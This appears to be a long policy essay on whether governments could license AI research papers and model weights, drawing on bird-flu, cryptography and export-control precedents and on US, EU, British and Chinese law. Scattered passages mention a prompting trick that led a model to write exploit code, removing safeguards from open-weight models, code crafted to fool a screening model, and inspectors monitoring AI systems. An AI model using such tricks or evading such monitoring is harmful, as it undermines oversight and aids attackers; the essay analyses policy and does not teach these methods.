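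In November 2011, the US biosecurity advisory board recommended that both papers leave out key details of how the teams had made the viruses. As with the 1918 influenza paper, its advice didn't bind the authors or the journals.

In March 2012, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity dropped its recommendation to cut details from the two bird flu papers, after the teams had revised them and said more about the benefits to public health. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. The cuts were also impractical because no system existed for giving the missing details to the health officials and scientists who needed them.

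*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. The Dutch government said that sending Fouchier's revised manuscript to *Science* in the United States would be an export under European rules on dual-use technology. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest in April and got it within days. *Science* published the paper in June, seven months after the board's first recommendation.

His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he hadn't needed permission, but in 2013 a Dutch court ruled that he had. The rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but the judges read both exemptions narrowly. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds and didn't decide whether the licence had been necessary, so a Dutch virologist with a similar paper would not have known whether it needed one.

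The licence itself delayed Fouchier by only a few days. The months of argument were more disruptive, as was flu researchers' suspension of such experiments for about a year. A security benefit is hard to identify, since both papers eventually appeared with their methods included, though laboratories may have used the delay to think about safety.

The episode left the American government with much the same powers as before. In 2016 the advisory board stated that officials couldn't force changes to a publication that the government didn't own or control. They could still stop paying for the research, and in 2014 they had suspended funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

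### Australia's permission to publish

Australia's rules come closest of all these to an ordinary licence for publication. Under the Defence Trade Controls Act, a person needs the defence minister's approval to publish technology from Part 1 of the country's export control list, which covers military items (Australian Government, October 2024). Publishing without approval is punishable by up to ten years in prison. The minister may approve publication if satisfied that it wouldn't prejudice Australia's security, defence or international relations, and must give reasons for refusing. The offence doesn't cover technology that someone has already lawfully made public.

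Part 2 of the list covers dual-use items, which are mostly commercial goods with possible military uses. Researchers don't need approval to publish these, because Parliament narrowed the offence to military technology in 2015, according to AustLII, a legal information service. The minister can still forbid a particular person to publish a particular item from either part, for up to 12 months at a time. While the minister considers a ban, the head of the department can impose one for up to 90 days.

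Other exceptions apply to the wider controls on transferring technology. UNSW (2022), a university in Sydney, told its researchers that these controls didn't cover fundamental research, information in the public domain, clinical trials or the minimum information needed for a patent application. In September 2024, the government extended the research exception to cover applied as well as basic research, according to Defence Export Controls (2025), the office that handles permits.

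The postdoc's method isn't a military item, so in Australia she wouldn't need approval to post it. If the government added efficient training methods to the dual-use list, she could still publish unless the minister stopped her. That would burden far fewer researchers than requiring a licence for every paper. But the minister could stop her only after hearing about the draft before she posted it, so the best way for her to avoid a ban would be to keep the draft secret until then.

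### Which of these cases AI research resembles

Four features of each field help explain the differences in outcome. Some entries are approximate, especially those for Australia, whose list covers many kinds of technology.

| Field | Capable groups | Physical bottleneck | State funding | Commercial demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Few | Nuclear material and heavy industry | Nearly all | Small, apart from nuclear power |
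| Wartime inventions | Many | Depended on the invention | Heavy, through war contracts | Large |
| Cryptography in the 1990s | Many | Almost none | Partial | Very large |
| Airborne H5N1 | Few | Secure laboratories and skilled staff | Nearly all | Small |
| Military technology in Australia | Mostly few | Often factories and special materials | Heavy | Mainly from governments |
| AI training methods | Many | Chips, mainly for large models | Small share | Very large |

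AI research has most in common with cryptography in the 1990s. Many groups can find new methods, most of the money is private, and businesses around the world want the results. The main difference is that anyone could run an encryption program on a home computer, while training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips.

AI shares that bottleneck with nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues rely on it in their proposed treaty, but it is weaker for AI. They put the price of 16 H100 chips, the treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster, at about $500,000 in 2025. Cloud companies also rent such chips by the hour, whereas no company rents out plutonium. Chips have many legitimate uses too, so a government can't treat everyone who wants them as a suspect.

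AI research has less in common with the H5N1 research, since many more groups can do AI research and companies pay for most of it. The postdoc's own situation is closer to Fouchier's. If she works on a public grant, the government could make review a condition of the money, but it couldn't impose that condition on a company with ten thousand chips of its own. Military technology in Australia also depends heavily on government money and customers, which AI companies can do without.

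Like AI, the wartime inventions combined private research and commercial use. But the companies were inventing during a world war, many had the government as a customer, and everyone expected the secrecy orders to end. Scher and colleagues want restrictions that could last for decades. Gross found that companies stayed away from a field long after a few years of secrecy, so these longer restrictions might also keep companies away from AI research, although that would matter less to people who want the research to slow down.

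Many groups can discover AI methods, but only a few can use them to build the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, about as long as the *Progressive* injunction lasted. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they would expect the halt to gain a couple of years. A licence that covered only papers would probably gain less time, because companies could keep developing methods in private.

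Software companies fought the export rules on encryption because they wanted to sell it abroad. AI companies mostly sell the use of their models, so a licence for papers would hurt their business much less, and the postdoc might have fewer powerful allies than Bernstein did.

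## Can a licensing body identify and police dangerous AI research?

A drug regulator receives a defined product and the results of human trials, whereas an office that licensed AI research would receive a draft paper, and the harm it feared would come from models that nobody had trained yet. If a postdoc submitted a method that cut the computation for small models by two-thirds, reviewers could probably confirm the saving within days. But they would need to know how much the method saves on the largest models and whether anyone would use the savings to build something dangerous. They could either judge from the draft or test the method at a larger scale.

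### How well anyone can predict a result

Experts who only read about an idea are poor at predicting how well it will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from recent papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards, and asked five specialists per pair which idea had done better on a set of standard tests. The specialists' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Counting only the best scorer on each topic, chosen afterwards, raised the figure to only 60%.

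The experiment used only 45 pairs, so the experts' true accuracy could easily be 60%, and they spent about nine minutes on each pair. But judging which of two methods had won on existing tests is easier than judging what the winner might lead to, which a licensing office would have to do.

AI forecasters do somewhat better. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs, and it got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right and 77% of a larger set. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five newer models could forecast the effects of 288 proposed changes to small machine-learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, but its forecasts explained only about half of the variation in results.

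All five models also underestimated the largest effects. For a change with an effect of two standard deviations, the best model typically forecast about 1.2. That isn't exactly a mistake, since a sensible forecaster who is unsure will shade guesses towards the average. It is awkward for a licensing office, though, because the rare paper with a very large effect is the one it most needs to catch, and that paper will tend to look more ordinary than it is. (A company that works on automated research led the study, and the programs came from old data-science competitions, so the figures may not carry over to large language models.)

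### Why a small trial can mislead

Running the method would be better than guessing its effect, but the result depends on the size of the trial. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated a gap of about 77 times at the scale of the largest models of 2017, because the biggest model in their experiments had 29 million parameters, under a quarter as many as the smallest GPT-2.

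A licensing office that ran a small trial in 2017 would have noticed the transformer but underestimated its advantage by a factor of nearly ten. Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half of the computation and seemed to help about equally at every size they tried. Multiplying the separate effects of the changes they tested would also have overestimated the combined gain, predicting training 21.7 times as efficient as with the LSTM when the actual figure was 7.9 times.

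The office could also overestimate a method, since many ideas that work in small models stop working in large ones. The postdoc's method might save nothing at scale, or far more than two-thirds. To find out, the office would need its own large cluster, or would have to ask a company with ten thousand chips to run the trial, which would give that company the method.

### A safety technique that made systems more useful

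The office would find it difficult to save work by exempting safety research, as the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-3 more truthful and less harmful, as well as more helpful. The team hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests and trained the model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second model would score highly.

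On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, the new model's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% before. It was also much more useful. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes RLHF as commercially valuable, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all the leading laboratories use it. But a reviewer reading the InstructGPT paper in March 2022 could easily have thought that it posed no risk of speeding up AI, because the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, a loss the team called an "alignment tax" and mostly removed. A reviewer in 2017 would have had even less evidence of a risk, because researchers were then using the technique on simulated robots and Atari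 games.

A licensing body could hardly have determined in advance how much RLHF would speed up AI, since well-informed people still disagree after seeing what happened. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one person guesses that ChatGPT did as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and credits most of its success to RLHF. Others think that training on well-written conversations would have worked nearly as well. One estimate in the thread is that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks.

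The same problem arises beyond RLHF. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that around half of the tests researchers use to measure AI safety closely track general capability, so a better safety score may simply reflect a better model. Techniques that make a model obey its developer can also help a malicious developer, which is why *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of dual-use risks. That seems reasonable to ask of authors. But if safety research needed no licence, the postdoc could ask for the exemption by arguing, truthfully, that cheaper training lowers the cost of safety experiments.

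### Finding the research

A licensing body can review only the work it knows about. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that eight H100 chips were enough for about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The estimate covers 36 innovations and relies on computing figures reported in the original papers. The researchers who introduced the transformer used hardware with less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100.

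Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so he left out failed attempts and much of the later work showing that the methods worked in large models. He also excluded secret company research and techniques applied after the main training, such as RLHF. His finding is good evidence that people can discover important methods on small machines, but not that small machines are enough to confirm that the methods work.

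Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. Confirming an idea at scale takes substantially more computing power, which makes the researcher easier to detect. Scher doesn't say how much more, but Barnett's data give a rough idea of where requirements are heading. The amount of hardware used to develop new methods has been doubling about every year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s, which inspectors could find much more easily than eight. A strict limit might break the trend, though, because researchers who were short of chips would look for experiments that need fewer of them.

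Inspectors could also monitor people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. The count ranges from thousands, if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer.

If there are 30,000 such researchers, each submits two papers a year, and each review takes one working day, the office would need about 270 full-time reviewers. A government could afford that many, but it would be much harder to find 270 people who can recognise an advance as important as the transformer and would rather read other people's drafts than do their own research. Milton made a similar objection to the licensing of books in 1644.

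### What pre-publication review could miss

Pre-publication review is the closest to a licence of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue. Organisations and researchers that the authorities consider high-risk would submit their results before publication, and officials, perhaps helped by automated classifiers, would check that the work wasn't prohibited.

Such a review would miss anyone the authorities hadn't thought to put on the list, and the postdoc might well be one of them. It could come too late for researchers who work in public code repositories, which Scher says would have to change for high-risk work. A reviewer might pass a paper whose importance becomes clear only at scale. The review also wouldn't cover methods that a company uses without publishing them.

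Several other mechanisms would support the review:

| Mechanism | What inspectors would do | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Read research plans before work starts | Surprising results and unregistered projects |
| Monitoring of public research | Search papers and other public sources for prohibited work | Everything that stays private, while catching the rest only after release |
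| AI-assisted code review | Have a model screen the code and documents of high-risk organisations | Work on other computers, or code written to fool the model |
| Review of training runs | Check large, known clusters for new methods | Training in secret data centres |

Scher ranks the mechanisms by a rough judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. Pre-publication review comes eighth among the twelve for organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities, well below automated code review and resident auditors. The low ranking makes sense for a treaty meant to stop research, because a violator who wants to stay hidden won't submit a paper. Publication licensing is easier to police in this respect, because authors who want credit have to put their names on their work.

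### Why the office would lean towards refusal

Officials who license research have reasons to be too cautious. Evans and colleagues point out that people will blame an agency if it permits a paper and a disaster follows, but nobody will thank it for permitting a paper that leads to a cure fifteen years later. So officials will tend to overestimate the harm from a paper and underestimate its benefits.

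Even a small shift in caution can affect many papers. Suppose that 600 of the 60,000 papers submitted each year are dangerous, and that reviewers catch 80% of those while wrongly refusing 10% of the harmless ones. They miss 120 dangerous papers and block 5,940 harmless ones. If a scandal makes them stricter, so that they catch 95% but wrongly refuse 30%, they miss only 30 dangerous papers but block 17,820 harmless ones. Each additional dangerous paper they stop means blocking 132 more harmless ones. The public might accept that tradeoff for a virus recipe but not for a method that makes fraud slightly cheaper, and an official who fears blame has little reason to distinguish between them.

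Evans and colleagues infer this bias from the structure of the job and don't measure it. An AI regulator would also face pressure the other way, from rich companies and from politicians who want to stay ahead of China. Evans and colleagues' own example of a badly designed body suggests that such pressure matters. The US National Institutes of Health coordinated the biosecurity board that advised on the H5N1 papers, and was also a main funder of that kind of research. In 2014 it dismissed the board's original members just as concern about such experiments was growing. An agency that funds research may be too lenient about it, so it matters a lot where in government a regulator sits.

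Researchers who couldn't predict a licensing office's decisions would also censor themselves. A postdoc might spend a year on a method before she has a draft. If she thought there was a one-in-five chance that the office would block the paper, she might choose a topic less likely to be blocked, and the office's record of refusals would not include the work she gave up.

Evans and colleagues reject two ways of reassuring a researcher who worries that the licensing office will refuse her paper. The office could give extra weight to scientific freedom, but she would still have to guess how much weight officials would give it in her case. It could refuse a paper only on strong evidence of danger, but that evidence might emerge after she had done the work, so this rule would only delay her worry.

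Nobody has measured how a licence for AI papers would affect researchers' choice of topics. The nearest evidence is Gross's finding that companies moved away from fields in which the government had kept many of their wartime patents secret. Scher expects a criminal ban on frontier research to cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. Scher considers such a fall a success, but much of it would be damage if a licensing office meant to stop only a few dangerous papers.

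### Safeguards borrowed from free speech law

Evans and colleagues want the regulator to be independent, which would help it resist political pressure, and staffed so that its members gain less from exaggerating danger. Neither measure would entirely remove the fear of blame, since members would still face criticism in the press after a disaster.

They would also require stronger reasons for more intrusive measures. Withdrawing a grant might need only an important public purpose, but suppressing a paper would have to pass a test modelled on strict scrutiny, the standard Colorado's therapy ban now has to meet. Among other things, the regulator would have to show that no milder measure would work.

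In the postdoc's case, the office would struggle to explain why controls on chips or on finished models wouldn't be enough. It could easily explain this for working instructions on how to remove the safeguards from a dangerous open-weight model, because people already have the model on their computers.

The remaining safeguard is the rule that a regulator may cite only dangers that all reasonable people recognise. Evans and colleagues don't list these dangers, but a government could draw up a closed list and allow officials to refuse a paper only for a reason on it. Authors would then have a better idea of which papers could be refused.

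American biosecurity rules, some of which apply only to named pathogens, show how such a list can fail. Evans and colleagues note that the Department of Agriculture's list included avian influenza, while the health department's left it out. The health department's list also omitted horsepox, a relative of smallpox. In 2017 scientists showed how to build horsepox from its genetic sequence, and critics accused them of publishing a roadmap for making smallpox. The US advisory board had recommended in 2010 that regulators look at what a genetic sequence does rather than which organism it comes from.

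An AI licensing office could define dangerous research by listing either methods or harmful outcomes. A list of methods would tell researchers in advance whether they needed permission, but it would miss the new methods that research aims to produce. A list of outcomes would cover new methods, but someone would have to predict which papers lead to those outcomes, which neither experts nor models do well. Authors could often avoid a numerical rule, such as requiring a licence for any method that halves the cost of training, by choosing a comparison that kept the saving under the limit. Gundlach and colleagues found that the saving depends on the size of the model and on which older method is used for comparison.

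Evans and colleagues cite a 2014 proposal to cut the number of high-containment biology laboratories in the United States from about 1,500 to between 25 and 50, which would leave far fewer places to supervise. A licensing body could not restrict AI research to a few sites in the same way, because some of it needs only a room with eight chips.

### When no human author applies

All of this assumes that a person does the research and wants to publish it. AI systems can already propose a change to a program, run the experiment and suggest what to try next, though people still play an important part at the leading companies. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect.

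A licensing office could treat whoever runs an AI system as the applicant, just as a drug company, not its laboratory equipment, applies to the FDA. That works if the company wants to publish. But a company's AI system might test a thousand training methods in a week and put the best ones straight into the next model without anyone writing a paper, so a publication licence would never apply.

Controls that rely on people would also weaken if AI systems did more of the research. The threat of prison or lost job prospects wouldn't deter an AI system, and with fewer people involved there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. A list of high-risk researchers would become less useful, because someone with no training in machine learning could download a capable model and have it do the work. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially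 if they are small enough to run on ordinary computers.

Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, though, so inspectors could be far more intrusive. Scher suggests screening what models read and write for signs of prohibited research, or allowing chips to run only approved models. Both would work only on chips the inspectors know about, and similar technology for stopping people from copying films and music has a poor record. Another suggestion is to keep models from becoming good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. Such a limit would also make the models worse at ordinary programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

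If AI systems wrote papers, the office would probably need AI reviewers to keep up. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2026) already trains models with only 8 billion parameters to predict which of two research ideas will do better. But an accurate reviewer would itself be dual use. The paper suggests using its forecaster to train systems that come up with research ideas, and a developer who obtained the office's reviewer could use it to pick the methods most worth trying.

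## What current law permits for AI papers and model weights

In late 2026 the postdoc could post her paper from Boston, Berlin or London without government permission. The law is less settled on model weights and on access to the most powerful models. The table applies only if neither her paper nor the model contains anything a country controls separately, such as weapon designs.

| | Publishing her paper | Posting a model's weights | Selling access to a model |
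|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No licence | No licence | No licence since 30 June, though officials ask some developers to limit access |
| European Union | No licence | No licence, but legal duties for developers of general-purpose models | The same duties, with more paperwork |
| Britain | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| China | Export licence possible for listed technologies | Export licence possible for listed technologies | Security assessment and registration for many public services |

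### Blocking a paper in an American court

The First Amendment makes American courts especially hostile to prior restraints. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close scandalous newspapers. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

In 1971 the government asked the Supreme Court to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats these words as the test for blocking a paper. They come from a concurring opinion that only one other justice joined, but a judge later relied on them when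 he stopped *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

The government could easily show that publishing the postdoc's method was irreversible. It would struggle to show that the damage was direct or immediate, because someone would first have to train a large model with the method and then misuse it or lose control of it. Mark and Scher consider classifying dangerous AI research a sound policy, but they expect a court to demand hard evidence, which the government had for the hydrogen bomb but, as of September 2025, did not have for AI. Working instructions for removing a model's safeguards would come closer to meeting the test, if officials could show that the unprotected model helped people make a biological weapon.

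Classifying a paper doesn't by itself stop anyone from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified, and the government still had to go to court to try to block their publication. The government can prosecute people who leak secrets, but a public trial may expose more of them, so officials often prefer internal discipline. The threat of discipline works on employees with security clearances but has little effect on university researchers who have never had one.

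### What a permit system has to include

A permit system is also a prior restraint, even if officials approve nearly every application. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts require when such a system covers speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal.

The requirement of clear standards comes in large part from a 1969 case in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Fred Shuttlesworth, a civil rights leader who had marched without a permit in Birmingham, Alabama. Officials there could refuse a parade permit for reasons as vague as "decency" or "convenience". The rules on speed and the burden of proof come from a 1965 case about a Baltimore cinema owner who had shown a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The Court held that a censor must either approve a film quickly or go to court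 and prove that the law doesn't protect the film.

An office that licensed AI papers could meet some of these conditions. An exhaustive list of dangers would give it clearer standards, and judges could examine a secret method in a closed hearing. The office would find it harder to make decisions that were both fast and well informed. If the reviewers needed a large training run to learn whether the postdoc's method scaled, they might run out of time, and the burden of proof would then favour her.

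Even with good procedures, the office would also need a legal ground for refusing her paper. Maryland's censors could screen films for obscenity because the state was already allowed to ban obscene films. The safeguards control how officials make decisions but don't expand what they may ban. So a licensing system for papers would need all four safeguards, and each refusal would have to be based on a danger serious enough to justify suppressing protected speech.

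Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licensing the release of models. They point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving "material support" to terrorist groups, even when applied to a charity that wanted to teach two such groups to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government didn't have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. By analogy, the government might be able to restrict a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons before anyone had used it that way.

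But the charity wanted to work directly with known terrorist groups, and the Court said the ban didn't cover independent speech. The postdoc would be publishing for strangers, so *Holder* gives more support to checking who uses a powerful model than to checking what researchers write.

Any licensing system would also need a new law, because an agency couldn't impose licensing by itself. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of great economic or political importance.

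### Whether weights are speech

Courts protect computer code when people use it to express ideas, but they let governments regulate what code does. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the hacker magazine *2600* from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that code can be expressive but allowed the order because it targeted what the program did. A judge could treat a script that strips the safeguards from an AI model the same way and still protect an article explaining how the script works.

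Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic papers, though it may protect commercial research less. They think it probably also protects training algorithms, because engineers read and discuss the code. In their view, weights probably get no protection, because nobody discusses a model's individual numbers, and the numbers serve as instructions for a machine, much like the version of a program that a computer executes. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) also describes weights as mainly machine-readable instructions.

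An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, and the appeals court later withdrew the ruling that protected Bernstein's encryption code.

Scholars also disagree about how the First Amendment applies to what models write. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that someone produces with a model as that person's speech, without giving the model any rights of its own. Barthold goes further in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that AI companies express themselves when they choose training data and design guardrails. The legal scholar Salib counters that a model's answer isn't a communication from any protected speaker. He would still give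 it the weaker protection that applies when a government regulates tools for speech, such as loudspeakers.

Barthold's argument about listeners is stronger for hosted models than for downloads, because a government that banned downloading a model could still let people ask it questions online. A better argument for protecting weights is that scientists use them to check one another's results. If the postdoc posts her small models alongside her paper, they serve much the same purpose as a table of data. This argument is less convincing for a company that releases a finished product.

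On 28 October 2026, Vagle proposed that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Mark and Scher similarly advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection. This is sensible because, if courts later decided that weights are speech, they could strike down a system without safeguards in the first lawsuit against it.

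A strict deadline means that some applications will succeed only because officials ran out of time. That mistake matters little with a film, but model weights can't be recalled once they are released. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring developers to share a model with the office well before its planned release, so that testing is nearly finished when the deadline starts to run.

### Why published files escape export law

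The Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain technology abroad. Revealing it to a foreigner inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export", can also require a licence. Two exemptions keep most academic research outside these rules.

The first exemption covers published information, meaning information that anyone may get and pass on. It also lets an author send a manuscript to foreign co-authors or reviewers if she intends to publish it. The second exemption covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share widely. A researcher loses this exemption if she agrees to secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. The postdoc's paper would qualify for both exemptions, but a company's secret training method would qualify for neither.

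The export rules exempt published information, including model weights. If the government put a model on its control list, the developer might need a licence to email the weights to one engineer in Shanghai, but the rules would no longer apply once the developer had posted the weights publicly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list but left out published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, so by late 2026 the list had no entry designed for model weights.

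The US has already closed a similar gap for guns. Since 2020, the exemption for published information has excluded online files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. Articles about how the gun works remain exempt. A similar exception for the weights of very capable models would restrict files but not papers, though it would not affect weights already in circulation. Challengers would also ask a court to decide whether weights are speech.

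### The order against Fable and Mythos

The government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how far officials could stretch existing export rules. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that the administration had learned of a prompting trick that got Fable 5 to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the trick was narrow. On 12 June, three days after the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to deny both models to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

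Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China. But the order covered foreigners from all countries, and the letter didn't explain what the models would do for military intelligence.

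It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Its customers get answers to their questions but never see the weights. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as its release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce's best reply is that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But people can also work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and releasing that version to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export. Commerce had a stronger case regarding Anthropic's foreign employees who worked with the weights themselves.

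In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the government's legal authority plausible. He has suggested that a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That makes sense for an answer containing technical data for a missile, but it doesn't easily justify an order that Harvard Law Review says covered the models and not particular answers.

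Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. War on the Rocks reports that the company claimed the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". In 2018, Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual court review, so challengers mostly have to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

If the models counted as speech, the order would have failed several of the four tests for a permit system. It came in a confidential letter with no published standard, and it left it to Anthropic to convince the government that the models were safe. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials who fear an imminent cyberattack have good reason to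 act quickly and privately. That could justify a short emergency order, but Commerce could have set an end date and explained what Anthropic had to fix.

On 30 June, the US stopped requiring a licence to export Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". According to DW, Anthropic had promised, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. In August, Maldonado was still calling on Congress to decide who may shut down an AI model.

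Officials can restrict a model without a formal order, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Around the time Fable 5 returned, OpenAI launched the model to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The law firm Steptoe notes that the list was secret and nobody could apply to join it. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, the limited launch began with a request from two White House offices, and Lutnick personally pressed OpenAI's chief executive to get other agencies' agreement first. Officials discouraged a wider release without legally forbidding it, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

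### Europe, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI models and systems, so it doesn't cover papers. It also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product goes on the market.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers who release weights under a free licence are exempt from most of the documentation requirements unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

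None of this requires permission before release, though the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model afterwards.

The EU's list of controlled technology, as revised in November 2025, doesn't include AI training methods or model weights, so the postdoc's method doesn't currently need Europe's export exemption for basic research. If it did, a strict official might say the exemption doesn't apply, because the method has an obvious practical purpose and a Dutch court read the exemption narrowly in Fouchier's case.

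Britain gives publication unusually direct protection. Under section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002, ministers may not use export controls to restrict ordinary scientific communication, or to stop people from making information public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it must. This is weaker than the American rule, because ministers judge what is necessary when they make the order. Many foreigners also need clearance from the Foreign Office before they can start work in certain sensitive subjects at a British university, though they might not need permission to publish what they find there.

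China bans the export of some listed technologies and requires a licence for others. Since 2020, the technologies requiring a licence have included some in AI, such as personalised recommendation systems. In October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed 40 additions that would greatly extend both groups. But China's rules define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and it isn't obvious that a free paper or download qualifies. A Chinese researcher whose method is on the list would therefore be wise to ask before publishing it.

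Rules for AI services inside China are stricter. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. The rules exempt universities and companies that develop such systems without offering them to the public. On paper, Chinese law therefore also regulates the use of a model more tightly than writing about it.

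### Sanctions and who may publish

Sanctions can keep an author out of a journal or conference whatever the paper contains. In the United States, the Berman Amendment limits this by barring the president from using emergency economic powers to block "informational materials". In 2003, the Treasury Department nonetheless told IEEE, an engineering society, that it needed a licence to edit papers from Iran. The department reversed itself in 2004 and later allowed most publishing work with authors in sanctioned countries, though not with their governments.

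In March 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, reportedly told authors that it couldn't accept papers from institutions under a wide range of US sanctions. After Chinese scientific societies protested, it limited the rule to a shorter list of blocked people and organisations and acknowledged that the first version had gone further than the law required.

The United States keeps several lists of restricted parties, and conference organisers can easily confuse them. Some lists mainly stop Americans from exporting controlled goods to a company, which doesn't prevent a conference from reviewing that company's papers. Others forbid almost any dealings with those listed. Organisers risk heavy fines if they are too lenient but only angry authors if they are too strict, so they have reason to turn away people whom the law would let them publish.
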